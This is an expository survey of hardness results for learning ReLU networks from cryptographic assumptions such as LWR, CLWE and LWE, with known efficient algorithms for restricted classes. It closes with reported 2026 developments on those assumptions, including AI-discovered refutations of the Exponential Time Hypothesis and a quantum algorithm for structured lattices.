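Chen and colleagues refined the lift so that the output unit only adds up its inputs, so the network has two hidden layers by either count. Their hard functions come from learning with rounding (LWR), a relative of learning with errors. The label is a weighted sum of the input's entries, with secret weights, taken modulo q and rounded to one of p levels, where p is smaller than q. Rounding replaces the random error, which makes the label an exact function of the input.

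With the secret (3, 5) and modulus 17 from the cipher example, the list (2, 4) gives 9 and the list (5, 6) gives 11. Rounding to four levels means multiplying by 4/17 and taking the nearest whole number, so the labels are 2 and 3. To lift such functions, Chen and colleagues cut the line into q intervals of equal Gaussian probability instead of two halves.

Before the reduction modulo q, the weighted sum has only polynomially many possible values (0 to 128 in the example), and its value determines the label. The refined network adds up one term for each possible value. A term has to vanish if the sum has a different value, and also if any coordinate is too close to a cut. For two coordinates with gadget values s₁ and s₂, the second condition holds for any expression of the form

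ψ(s₁, s₂) − ψ(1, s₂) − ψ(s₁, 1) + ψ(1, 1).

Setting s₁ or s₂ to 1 makes the four terms cancel for any function ψ. The full formula for d coordinates has 2ᵈ terms, but a truncated formula suffices because it is extremely unlikely that more than a few coordinates are close to a cut at once. The truncated formula's size is only slightly more than polynomial in d, and adding irrelevant inputs makes the network's size polynomial in the total number of inputs.

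The theorem implies that an efficient learner for two-hidden-layer ReLU networks, given noise-free examples with Gaussian inputs, would solve LWR in slightly more than polynomial time. The same paper shows that, if LWR is hard, one-hidden-layer networks are hard to learn when the inputs are uniformly random bits. Neither proof covers one hidden layer with Gaussian inputs. The refined lift also yields an unconditional theorem about statistical-query algorithms.

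The hardness of LWR is less well supported than that of LWE. When the modulus is polynomial, the known reductions from LWE to LWR work only if the number of samples is bounded in advance, but a learner may use any polynomial number. Cryptographers still conjecture that LWR is hard in this setting, and several proposed encryption schemes depend on it.

### Learners that choose their own inputs

The original lift also works when the learner can query the target at any point. Suppose the target is the lifted version of a pseudorandom function f. An attacker without the key can answer a query at z by querying f at sign(z) and subtracting the gadget values. A learner that succeeded with such queries would therefore break the pseudorandom function.

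Chen and colleagues conclude that ReLU networks with some constant number of layers are hard to learn from queries if LWE is hard. They can specify the number of layers under the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, a standard assumption about exponentiation in certain groups. It gives pseudorandom functions with four layers of threshold gates, which makes networks with six layers of ReLUs, counting the one on the output, hard to learn. The learner may query any points, but its error is measured on Gaussian inputs. By contrast, an efficient algorithm can use queries to learn every ReLU network with one hidden layer.

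### Random weights

Random weights don't remove the hardness if the input distribution can be arbitrary. Daniely and Vardi's 2020 paper studies networks with n inputs and one hidden layer of about log² n ReLUs. The network adds up their outputs and clips the total to the range from 0 to 1. The weights into the hidden layer are drawn independently from a normal distribution, a uniform one, or another of several natural symmetric distributions. An adversary then inspects the weights and chooses the input distribution. If random K-SAT formulas are hard to refute, no efficient algorithm can guarantee against every such adversary that its squared error is at most 1/10 with probability 3/4 over the weights and its own randomness.

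The proof starts with networks whose hidden units take separate blocks of the input and all use the same unknown list of weights, each +1 or −1. These networks are hard to learn under the K-SAT assumption. The next step replaces the weights with random ones. Multiplying a weight by a random number and dividing its input by the same number leaves their product unchanged. For example, a weight of −1 and an input of 6 give −6. If the random number is −0.5, the weight becomes 0.5 and the input becomes −12, and their product is still −6. Since the random number is as likely to be positive as negative, the new weight has the same distribution whether the old one was +1 or −1. One can therefore randomise the weights without knowing them. The full proof uses a random matrix instead of separate numbers, so every hidden unit gets random weights on all n inputs.

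So no property shared by at least 90% of these random networks makes learning easy on every input distribution. The argument extends to convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to each patch of the input. In that case, it covers weights of the size engineers use to start training and inputs with norm at most √n, the typical norm of a standard Gaussian vector. But the inputs are far from Gaussian. They come from K-SAT constraints, transformed by the inverse of the matrix that randomised the weights.

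### Gaussian inputs and noisy weights together

For one hidden layer, restricting both the inputs and the weights does help. In 2021, Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan found an efficient algorithm for Gaussian inputs and a non-degenerate weight matrix, roughly one where no hidden unit's weights are close to a linear combination of the others'. A little random noise makes almost any weight matrix non-degenerate. This suggests using smoothed analysis, a compromise between worst-case and random weights. An adversary chooses the weights, Gaussian noise perturbs each of them, and the learner must succeed with high probability over the noise. The learner's running time is allowed to grow polynomially as the noise shrinks.

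*Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, 2023) shows that if local pseudorandom generators exist, no efficient algorithm learns networks with two hidden layers and a ReLU on the output unit from standard Gaussian inputs, even in the smoothed setting, where random noise is added to the network's parameters.

The attacker in this proof has to label examples as the noisy network would, although some of the network's weights depend on the secret seed. Daniely, Srebro and Vardi solve this by giving the network wide margins. Outside a narrow band around the cut, either every unit in the second hidden layer has an input of at most −1, or at least one has an input of 2 or more. The output unit subtracts the outputs of all these units from 1 and applies a ReLU. The noise is so small that it almost never changes a unit's input by more than 1/2 or a weight by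 more than 1/10.

If every unit in the second layer stays off, the noisy network outputs the output unit's constant, which the attacker knows. If any of them fires, its output is at least 1.5 and its weight has size at least 0.9, so it subtracts at least 1.35 from a constant of at most 1.1, and the network outputs 0. Either way, the label doesn't depend on the unknown weights. Inside the band, the attacker also needs the outputs of some other units, but their weights don't involve the seed.

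As a corollary, these networks are hard to learn from Gaussian inputs even if all their weight matrices are non-degenerate. A companion theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and a ReLU on the output unit. Adding noise to their weights does not make them easy to learn if each of the d inputs is a bit that equals 0 with probability 1/√d, plus a little Gaussian noise.

The noise in these proofs is tiny, so the hard networks are still close to hand-built ones. None of these theorems rules out an efficient algorithm for networks with two hidden layers, fully random weights and Gaussian inputs.

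### Data on a low-dimensional surface

According to the manifold hypothesis, images, which are neither Gaussian vectors nor random bits, lie on or near a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. In *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024) ask which properties of the surface would make networks learnable.

They measure smoothness by the surface's reach, the largest distance such that every point closer than that to the surface has a single nearest point on it. A circle's reach is its radius. A surface with a large reach bends gently and never passes close to itself.

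Neural networks can be hard to learn even when the inputs lie on a low-dimensional manifold that bends gently. Kiani and colleagues construct a one-dimensional curve in the n-dimensional cube whose reach grows like n^α, for any α below 1/2. The curve visits the regions near about 2^(n^(1−2α)) corners of the cube, in an order that changes one bit at a time. For α = 1/4 and n = 10,000, the reach is of order 10 and the number of corners is about 2¹⁰⁰. A random point on the curve behaves much like a string of random bits, so the hardness of learning parities carries over. The main theorem shows that statistical-query algorithms need exponentially many queries to learn networks with one hidden layer on this curve. A second version extends the hardness result to all efficient algorithms, under an assumption about pseudorandom functions.

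What makes learning tractable is a limit on the surface's volume. If the number of dimensions is fixed and polynomially many samples come close to almost every point, the learner can copy the label of the nearest sample. This works because a network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial weights cannot change its output too abruptly. Two conditions guarantee such coverage:

- a positive lower bound on Ricci curvature, which makes the surface close up on itself as a sphere does;
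- a reach that grows faster than √n, which is the length of the cube's diagonal.

The case where the reach grows exactly like √n is open.

In experiments, networks trained on 1,000 points from a ten-dimensional sphere reached a low test error regardless of the surrounding space's dimension. On the winding curve, training succeeded when the surrounding space had few dimensions but failed when it had many, even with fresh examples at every step.

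The positive theorem is hard to apply to real images because the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the dimension of the surface. Halving the distance between neighbouring samples on a d-dimensional surface takes about 2ᵈ times as many samples. Kiani and colleagues estimate that the surface has 66 to 120 dimensions for 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, depending on the digit, and 125 to 596 for pictures of clothing. Because the dimension varies so much, they place real images in an intermediate regime that neither of their theorems covers.

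## How small can a network be and stay hard on Gaussian inputs?

If learning with rounding is hard, no efficient algorithm learns every ReLU network with two hidden layers from Gaussian inputs, even when the labels are exact. A single ReLU is easy to learn. How hard networks with one hidden layer are to learn depends on how many units they have, whether the units can cancel each other out, and whether the labels contain a little noise.

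### Learning with errors on Gaussian inputs

The inputs in learning with errors (LWE) are lists of whole numbers modulo p. In 2021, Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang introduced a version with Gaussian inputs, called continuous learning with errors, or CLWE. The secret is a random direction w, a vector of length 1 in d dimensions. Each sample consists of a standard Gaussian vector x and a label

z = γ⟨x, w⟩ + ξ (mod 1),

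where ⟨x, w⟩ is the component of x along w, γ is a fixed frequency, and ξ is a small Gaussian error. Reducing modulo 1 discards the whole-number part. The task is to tell such samples from pairs in which z is uniformly random and unrelated to x.

For example, let d = 100 and γ = 20. Moving x by 0.05 along w takes the label through a full cycle, so the inputs with labels near 0 lie on thin parallel layers 0.05 apart. *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (Song, 2024) describes such layered distributions, known as Gaussian pancakes. Their projection onto any direction that isn't very close to w looks like an ordinary Gaussian.

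A search for w therefore needs a fine grid. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (Song, Zadik and Bruna, 2021) shows that if the label is the cosine of 2πγ⟨x, w⟩, a guess within 1/(4πγ) of w predicts better than a constant. In the example this distance is about 0.004, and a grid that fine has very roughly 250¹⁰⁰, or 10²⁴⁰, directions. When the noise is a small constant, on the order of d log γ samples are enough for the search, so the amount of data is again not the obstacle.

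Bruna and colleagues proved that CLWE is hard if γ is at least 2√d (20 in the example) and the noise is at least some inverse polynomial in d. An efficient algorithm that could distinguish CLWE samples from random ones, even with a small advantage, would give an efficient quantum algorithm for GapSVP with a polynomial approximation factor. Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan later showed that LWE reduces to CLWE.

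### A single periodic neuron

A periodic neuron computes φ(γ⟨x, w⟩), where φ has period 1. One choice is a triangle wave that rises from −1/4 to 1/4 with slope 1 and falls back with slope −1. Song and colleagues observed that applying φ to the labels of CLWE samples turns them into examples of such a neuron.

Suppose γ⟨x, w⟩ is 7.300 and the error is 0.001, so the CLWE label is 7.301 mod 1 = 0.301. The triangle wave φ is 0 at 0, peaks at 0.25 and then falls, so φ(0.301) = 0.199. The neuron's true output is φ(7.300) = φ(0.300) = 0.200. Dropping the 7 doesn't change the output because φ has period 1, and the error is still at most 0.001 because φ's slope is never steeper than 1.

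If the original labels are unrelated to x, the new ones are too. An efficient weak learner, even an improper one, would therefore solve CLWE, as in the earlier proofs.

However, the error in the new labels depends on x. It has the same sign as ξ where the wave rises and the opposite sign where it falls. Song and colleagues state their theorem for learners that tolerate adversarial noise, meaning any errors up to a small bound. The problem may therefore be hard only because of this noise, and the same neuron may be easy to learn with ordinary random noise. A periodic neuron is also not a ReLU network. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can approximate it, but the approximation error then counts as further adversarial noise.

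### Four hundred ReLUs in a row

Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, remove both limitations.

The reduction masks the CLWE error by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every new label. The CLWE error then only shifts the label's bell curve slightly, and no test can reliably detect a shift much smaller than σ. If the learner uses m samples, the reduction starts from CLWE samples whose error has a standard deviation of at most σ/(100m). The whole training set is then so close to one with purely Gaussian noise that the learner's chance of success changes by at most 0.4 percentage points. For σ = 0.01 and a million samples, the standard deviation of the CLWE error must be at most 10⁻¹⁰. Since m and 1/σ are polynomial in d, the error is still an inverse polynomial in d, and CLWE remains hard.

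The second step replaces the periodic neuron with a network that equals it exactly on a bounded interval. Writing (t)₊ for ReLU(t), two periods of the triangle wave, from −1 to 1, are

φ(t) = (t + 1)₊ − 2(t + ¾)₊ + 2(t + ¼)₊ − 2(t − ¼)₊ + 2(t − ¾)₊ − (t − 1)₊.

The first ReLU starts the wave with slope 1. Each of the next four reverses the slope, and the last one returns it to 0. At t = ¼, the terms sum to 1.25 − 2 + 1 = 0.25, the wave's peak. Each further period needs two more ReLUs, so a wave from −R to R needs 4R + 2 ReLUs.

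If γ = 20 and the component ⟨x, w⟩ runs from −5 to 5, then γ⟨x, w⟩ runs from −100 to 100, so the wave has 200 periods and the network needs 402 ReLUs. For a Gaussian input, ⟨x, w⟩ falls outside −5 to 5 about once in 1.7 million draws. In general, the interval for ⟨x, w⟩ must extend slightly further than order √(log d) on each side so that a polynomial number of samples almost certainly all fall inside it. Multiplying by γ = 2√d gives a network width slightly above order √(d log d).

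If an efficient algorithm could weakly learn every one-hidden-layer ReLU network of width above order √(d log d), from Gaussian inputs and labels with inverse-polynomial Gaussian noise, it would give an efficient quantum algorithm for GapSVP with a polynomial approximation factor.

The theorem holds even when the labels have very little noise. The best constant prediction for the triangle wave has a mean squared error of about 0.021, while noise with σ = 0.01 has a variance of 0.0001, so the network accounts for 99.5% of the variation in the labels. Under the lattice assumption, no efficient learner can predict even an inverse-polynomial fraction of that variation for every w.

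Narrower networks are hard too, by the padding argument that Klivans and Sherstov used for halfspaces. If w involves only n of the d inputs, the width only has to exceed about √(n log n), and n can be any fixed power of d. So for any ε > 0, networks with d inputs and d^ε hidden units are hard under the same assumption.

### Why the labels need noise

Without noise, the cosine neuron is easy to learn. Song and colleagues prove this with the LLL algorithm, which Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász published in 1982. LLL finds fairly short lattice vectors in polynomial time, but they can be exponentially longer than the shortest one, so LLL doesn't solve GapSVP with a polynomial factor.

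A one-dimensional case shows the idea. Let the label be cos(2πsx) for an unknown number s. The label reveals how far sx is from the nearest whole number, but not which whole number that is or on which side of it sx lies. Suppose this distance is 0.300 for x = 1 and 0.151 for x = 1.37. Then s = K₁ ± 0.300 and 1.37s = K₂ ± 0.151 for some whole numbers K₁ and K₂, so

1.37(K₁ ± 0.300) = K₂ ± 0.151.

If K₁ is between 0 and 10, only K₁ = 2 and K₂ = 3 fit, with plus signs on both sides, which gives s = 2.3. The value −2.3 produces the same labels. But if the second distance could be wrong by 0.03, s = 6.7 would also fit.

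In d dimensions, any d + 1 inputs satisfy a linear relation, which gives one equation with 2d + 2 unknown whole numbers. LLL finds these numbers, and solving an ordinary linear system then gives w. The method needs only d + 1 samples. But the number of candidate combinations grows exponentially with d, so some wrong combinations come extremely close to fitting, and even slight noise could hide the difference. The theorem therefore requires noise of at most e^(−(d log d)³), which in ten dimensions means labels correct to about 5,300 decimal places.

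Noise can protect the secret even when it is much smaller than any inverse polynomial. Li and colleagues extend their theorem to noise with a standard deviation of 2^(−d^η), for any η below 1/2, using somewhat wider networks. With η = 1/3, an efficient learner could be used to approximate GapSVP in n dimensions within a factor of 2^(O(√n)). Song and colleagues note that known polynomial-time lattice algorithms achieve only factors that are essentially exponential in n.

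Nobody knows whether one-hidden-layer networks in general are hard to learn from Gaussian inputs and exact labels. Li and colleagues doubt that an algorithm that works only with exponentially small noise would have much practical value, because real measurements are never that precise. The question matters more for theory, since an answer would show whether a secret in the network can be hard to recover even without noise. *Information Loss Is All You Need* (2026) proves a noise-free hardness result from the worst-case hardness of lattice problems instead of learning with rounding, but for networks with two hidden layers and inputs uniform on a finite grid.

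### Networks that efficient algorithms can learn

The hard network of 402 ReLUs has an unusual structure. All its units have the same weights and differ only in their biases, the constants added to the weighted sums, and the network combines their outputs with alternating signs. Learning algorithms exist for several classes of networks that exclude this construction.

In 2024, Zarifis and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm for learning a single neuron, according to Li and colleagues. Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan's algorithm for wider networks allows biases and both signs, but it requires non-degenerate weights, so it doesn't cover the hard network, whose weight vectors are all parallel.

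Other algorithms allow arbitrary weight vectors but no biases. Without biases, the wave construction collapses, because units with parallel weights add up to a function with a single bend. The target is then

f(x) = λ₁ReLU(⟨u₁, x⟩) + … + λₖReLU(⟨uₖ, x⟩),

where the uᵢ have length 1, and the learner knows a bound on the sum of the |λᵢ|.

This function depends only on the part of x that lies in the space spanned by the k weight vectors. If the learner can find that space, it can search there for a good network in time that no longer grows exponentially with d. To find the space, the learner averages the label times Hermite polynomials of the input. For each even order ℓ, this gives a moment, an array of dˡ numbers that combines the ℓ-fold products of each weight vector's entries. The simplest moment, ℓ = 2, is a matrix whose eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues lie in the space.

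Low-order moments can miss some of the directions, because units with opposite signs may almost cancel. Diakonikolas and Kane (2023), in *Efficiently Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks via Schur Polynomials*, give the example

ReLU(⟨v, x⟩) + ReLU(⟨u, x⟩) − ReLU(⟨u + v, x⟩),

which is 0 unless ⟨v, x⟩ and ⟨u, x⟩ have opposite signs. When u and v are close together, that almost never happens.

*Learning Narrow One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (2023) gave the first algorithm that runs in polynomial time for every constant k. The exponent in its running time is k^(O(log² k)). The algorithm recovers a few weight vectors at a time, subtracts them from the target and repeats, and the errors grow with each round. In *A faster and simpler algorithm for learning shallow networks*, Chen and Narayanan (2023) proved that a single round provides enough information, which reduced the time to (dk/ε)^(O(k²))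 when the |λᵢ| add up to at most 1. Their algorithm uses moments of order up to about 2k². Diakonikolas and Kane showed that moments up to an order proportional to k suffice, because a direction that barely affects these moments also barely affects the higher ones. Their algorithm takes time (dk/ε)^(O(k)).

This is polynomial for constant k but quickly becomes impractical as k grows. With 100 inputs, the order-6 moment tensor has 10¹² entries. All of these algorithms only correlate labels with functions of the input, and any such algorithm needs a running time of about d^(Ω(k)).

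### Networks whose units cannot cancel

In October 2026, researchers found polynomial-time algorithms for bias-free networks in which every λᵢ is positive. *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in d, k and 1/ε, even if the weight vectors are arbitrarily close to each other. Earlier algorithms for this class took more than polynomial time in either k or 1/ε.

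The algorithm picks a random probe direction v and uses the moments to estimate the matrix

λ₁|⟨u₁, v⟩|^(2p) u₁u₁ᵀ + … + λₖ|⟨uₖ, v⟩|^(2p) uₖuₖᵀ.

Every term is positive, so none can cancel another. The power 2p also magnifies small differences. If the probe's component along u₁ is twice its component along any other weight vector, then for p = 10 the first term counts about a million times as much as any other term with the same λ. The matrix's leading eigenvector then points almost exactly along u₁. Weight vectors close to u₁ are not a problem, since they pull the eigenvector in nearly the same direction.

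With enough probes, the learner gets a list that contains a rough approximation to every weight vector that matters. It then refines the candidates in rounds, discards those that match no unit, and keeps at most k. Finally, it fits the coefficients by convex regression. If the probes were ordinary Gaussian vectors, the estimates would need more than polynomially many samples, so the algorithm uses complex-valued ones, for which the estimation errors grow more slowly.

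*Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs* (Zheng, 2026) gives another polynomial-time algorithm for the same class. Unlike the LLL attack, which depends on exact labels, it works when the labels contain random noise of bounded variance.

These results do not conflict with the hardness theorem, because a sum of ReLUs with positive coefficients can't oscillate like a wave, even if it has biases. Such a sum is convex, and along any line a convex function can switch from falling to rising only once. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that it is still an open question whether a fully polynomial algorithm exists for bias-free networks with coefficients of both signs.

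### One unit with arbitrary labels

In the results so far, some network in the class fits the data up to a little noise. In agnostic learning, where the labels can be arbitrary, even a single halfspace is hard to learn on Gaussian inputs. Song credits the 2023 cryptographic proofs of this to Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren, and to Tiegel. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) extends the result to halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin.

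Their proof also starts from CLWE. It replaces each label with +1 if it falls in the first half of the cycle and −1 if it falls in the second, so the positive and negative inputs form alternating thin bands. For γ = 20, the halfspace of points with ⟨x, w⟩ > 0 is right on about 50.5% of inputs, compared with 50% for every halfspace if the labels are random. The bands on each side of its boundary almost cancel, but Gaussian inputs are densest at the centre, so the positive band just inside the halfspace and the negative band just outside it contain slightly more inputs than the bands after them.

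A learner that always came close enough to the best halfspace would detect this difference. Lower frequencies make the bands wider and the difference larger, so the result is strongest for the lowest frequency at which CLWE is still hard. Assuming that LWE takes nearly exponential time, Huang and Juba conclude that no polynomial-time algorithm can always get within 1/(log d)^(1/2+c) of the best halfspace's error, for any c > 0.

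In these examples, even the best halfspace is wrong almost half the time. Known algorithms do much better when some halfspace fits well. Huang and Juba report that on Gaussian inputs, polynomial-time algorithms achieve an error of at most a constant times the best possible. For a single ReLU with any bias, Zheng cites a constant-factor guarantee by Guo and Vijayaraghavan, also for Gaussian inputs.

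### The frontier in December 2026

The table lists the main results for standard Gaussian inputs, where k is the number of hidden units. Its hardness results apply to all efficient algorithms.

| Architecture | Label noise | Assumption | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One halfspace through the origin | Arbitrary labels | LWE takes nearly exponential time | Hard to get within 1/(log d)^(1/2+c) of the best error (Huang and Juba) |
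| k ReLUs, positive outputs, no biases | None or random | None | Polynomial in d, k and 1/ε (Diakonikolas and colleagues; Zheng) |
| k ReLUs, both signs, no biases | None | None | Time (dk/ε)^(O(k)) (Diakonikolas and Kane) |
| More than order √(d log d) ReLUs, both signs, biases | Inverse-polynomial Gaussian | GapSVP is hard for quantum computers | Hard to learn even weakly (Li and colleagues) |
| The same networks | None | – | Open |
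| Two hidden layers | None | Learning with rounding is hard | Hard (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues) |

For some widths, neither a polynomial-time algorithm nor a hardness proof is known. If k grows like log d, the time bound (dk/ε)^(O(k)) is no longer polynomial, but the hardness proof doesn't cover networks that small, because the network of Li and colleagues still has a fixed power of d hidden units after padding.

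## How safe are the assumptions behind these theorems?

Every theorem so far that rules out all efficient learners assumes that some problem is hard, which nobody has proved. In autumn 2026, AI models refuted one well-known hardness assumption and weakened another. The theorems about neural networks don't rely on either, but the second is closely related to one they do rely on.

### If P equals NP

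If P = NP, every class of polynomial-size networks is efficiently learnable. In the earlier example, the network has 1,000 weights of 32 bits each and the learner has 2.2 million labelled examples. The learner first tests whether some weight setting whose first bit is 0 reproduces all the labels. This problem is in NP, because anyone can check a proposed setting by running the network on the examples, so if P = NP a fast algorithm solves it. If such a setting exists, the learner fixes the first bit at 0, and otherwise at 1. It then repeats the test for each remaining bit, keeping the earlier bits fixed, and after 32,000 tests it has a network that fits the data.

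This works on every input distribution and for any architecture whose weights take polynomially many bits. It also works with noisy labels if the learner checks whether some setting of the weights keeps the total error below a threshold.

If P = NP, a fast algorithm could break any public-key cipher, because a guessed private key is quick to check. A proof that factoring or learning with errors (LWE) is hard would therefore prove P ≠ NP, which nobody knows how to do. The evidence for these assumptions is that many people have looked for fast algorithms and found none.

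P ≠ NP would probably not be enough either. It implies only that some instances of some problems are hard, but a cipher needs random keys to be hard to find.

### Which theorem needs which assumption

| Assumption | Networks that are hard to learn if it holds | Proof | Efficient quantum attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring or breaking RSA is hard | Majority circuits with a constant number of layers | Kearns and Valiant; Naor and Reingold | Shor's algorithm |
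| Decisional Diffie–Hellman | Six layers of ReLUs, counting the output, even if the learner can query the target | Chen and colleagues | Shor's algorithm |
| GapSVP and SIVP are hard for quantum computers | One hidden layer of N^ε threshold units, on ciphertexts | Klivans and Sherstov | None known |
| GapSVP is hard for quantum computers | One hidden layer, Gaussian inputs, slightly noisy labels | Li and colleagues | None known |
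| Learning with rounding is hard | Two hidden layers, Gaussian inputs, exact labels | Chen and colleagues | None known |
| Local pseudorandom generators exist | One hidden layer on special inputs; two hidden layers and an output ReLU on Gaussian inputs | Daniely and Vardi | None known |
| Random K-SAT formulas are hard to refute | One hidden layer with random weights, on inputs an adversary chooses | Daniely and Vardi | None known |

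Shor's algorithm would let a large quantum computer factor numbers and compute discrete logarithms in polynomial time. The first two theorems therefore apply only to learners that run on ordinary computers, for which Shor's algorithm doesn't make factoring any easier.

For some classes of networks, hardness follows from more than one assumption. Networks with one hidden layer are hard to learn on arbitrary input distributions if either lattice problems are hard or local pseudorandom generators exist. When the inputs are standard Gaussian, the proofs for these networks rely only on the hardness of lattice problems, so that result is the most vulnerable to better lattice algorithms.

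### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether a formula with at most three variables in each constraint has a satisfying assignment. With n variables, exhaustive search tries 2ⁿ assignments. Cook (2026) recounts in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that in 1985 Monien and Speckenmeyer published a better algorithm, with a running time that grows like 1.618ⁿ. For 100 variables, this reduces about 10³⁰ steps to about 8 × 10²⁰, but the growth is still exponential. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) held that exponential growth is unavoidable, meaning that for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(cn) steps.

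In October 2026, AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI independently proved the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) false. *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. The algorithm runs in 2^(o(n)) time, so the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. It also counts the satisfying assignments, which is harder than deciding whether any exist. Anthropic formalised the result in the proof checker Lean. OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October, also with a Lean proof. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler refutation.

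The speed-up appears only on formulas too large for any computer to store. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used OpenAI's parameter choices to calculate how large a formula must be before the algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. For the version in the main text of OpenAI's paper, the formula needs at least 2^(10^10) variables. A version in an appendix is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

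Theorems that rule out polynomial-time learners still hold because subexponential time can be far more than polynomial time. For example, 2^(n/log n) is subexponential, but for n = 2²⁰, or about a million, it is roughly 2^52,000, while n⁵ is only 2¹⁰⁰. A polynomial-time learner for the networks in the table would give a fast attack on a lattice problem, a generator or a cipher, and the new algorithms for 3-SAT do not give one. Cook points out that whether P = NP also remains open.

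Lower bounds on running time that rely on ETH no longer have a proof. Blum and Rivest's theorem about fitting a three-unit network is an example. One can translate a 3-SAT formula into a set-splitting problem, and that problem into training data whose number of inputs is roughly proportional to the length of the formula. If ETH had been true, fitting the network would have taken time exponential in the number of inputs. That bound is now unproven, but fitting the network is still NP-complete.

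### A faster quantum algorithm for structured lattices

The other development concerns lattices. In ordinary LWE, every equation has its own random list of coefficients, so n equations need n² random numbers, which makes public keys large. Many ciphers in use today save space by adding structure. In Ring-LWE, a single random list supplies n equations. Each new equation shifts the list one place to the right, and the number that drops off the end moves to the front with its sign reversed. For example, (2, 7, 1, 5) also gives (−5, 2, 7, 1), (−1, −5, 2, 7) and (−7, −1, −5, 2). For n = 256, this takes 256 random numbers instead of 65,536. Module-LWE combines several such blocks in a square grid, and the number of blocks along each side is called the rank.

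On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. It had shown its results two weeks earlier to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, or CIRG, which includes Chris Peikert and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who both worked on the reductions behind the network theorems. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the algorithm solves certain module-lattice problems, including some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, when the number n of entries in each block is a power of two. For rank k, it takes time

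n^(poly(k) · log n),

up to polynomial factors. CIRG's statement doesn't give approximation factors for these problems. For a fixed rank, the running time is n^(O(log n)), which is called quasi-polynomial. That is slightly more than polynomial and far less than the exponential time that cryptographers had expected.

The dependence on the rank matters in practice because ML-KEM, the American government's standard for exchanging encryption keys, reaches higher security levels by increasing the rank k while n stays at 256. Scott Aaronson, in an update that Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, notes that the consequences for encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can improve this dependence. For n = 256, n^(log₂ n) is only 2⁶⁴, but this ignores the rank and all the constants. CIRG estimates that attacking even the smallest version of ML-KEM would take far more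 than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, likewise concludes that the attack needs an extremely large n, while the standardised schemes use 256, 512 or 1,024.

None of the network theorems in the table uses Ring-LWE or Module-LWE. Klivans and Sherstov start from Regev's cipher, whose equations have independent coefficients, and the GapSVP assumption concerns arbitrary lattices. The new algorithm exploits a shift symmetry that a typical lattice lacks. Even if a theorem did depend on structured lattices, its hardness conclusion could still hold, because n^(O(log n)) grows faster than any polynomial.

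Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on unstructured lattice systems, and no better classical attack on mainstream systems of either kind. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattice systems are secure, along with other findings in the same collection that strengthen their theoretical foundation. An unsuccessful search is stronger evidence when more effort went into it. CIRG has asked AI companies to disclose what their models tried and for how long.

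### Attacks on unstructured LWE

Other work from 2026 deals with unstructured LWE directly. Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, describes an algorithm for ordinary computers that can tell LWE samples from random pairs in time 2^(Θ(n/ln ln n)). The saving is small, since ln ln n is about 1.9 for n = 1,000 and 2.6 for n = 1,000,000. Hu's analysis covers two ranges of parameters:

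- the modulus is polynomial in n, but the errors are smaller than any fixed power of n;
- the errors are polynomial in n, but the modulus is larger than any polynomial.

Regev's cipher falls outside both because its modulus and errors are polynomial. His reduction from lattice problems requires errors of at least about √n.

The refutation of ETH leads to a different attack, because one can write LWE as a system of constraints on the bits of the secret. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) used ChatGPT to work out the details, mainly for Ring-LWE with secrets made of 0s and 1s. This attack, too, takes subexponential time in n only if the errors are smaller than any fixed power of n. Unstructured LWE is a less convenient target because n equations contain n² separate coefficients, which makes the system of constraints correspondingly larger.

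These attacks matter most for theorems that assume nearly exponential hardness, such as Huang and Juba's bound for halfspaces and Tiegel's for intersections of very few halfspaces. An algorithm as fast as Hu's would still take nearly exponential time, so even if it worked for the parameters in those proofs, it would weaken their conclusions only slightly.

A polynomial-time quantum algorithm would do much more damage. *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, August 2026) claims to give one. The problem is to find a hidden number s from many quantum states, each a superposition of a random number x and x + s. Known reductions would turn such an algorithm into polynomial-time quantum algorithms for LWE and for approximating shortest vectors within a polynomial factor in any lattice. These would refute the lattice assumptions in the table.

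The claim has not held up so far. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry proved a theorem against Simon's approach and said they knew of no repair that meaningfully avoids it. Simon posted a revised version on 8 October, but the three had not withdrawn their result as of 11 October. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* on 30 November that generic LWE and lattice problems were "apparently still standing".

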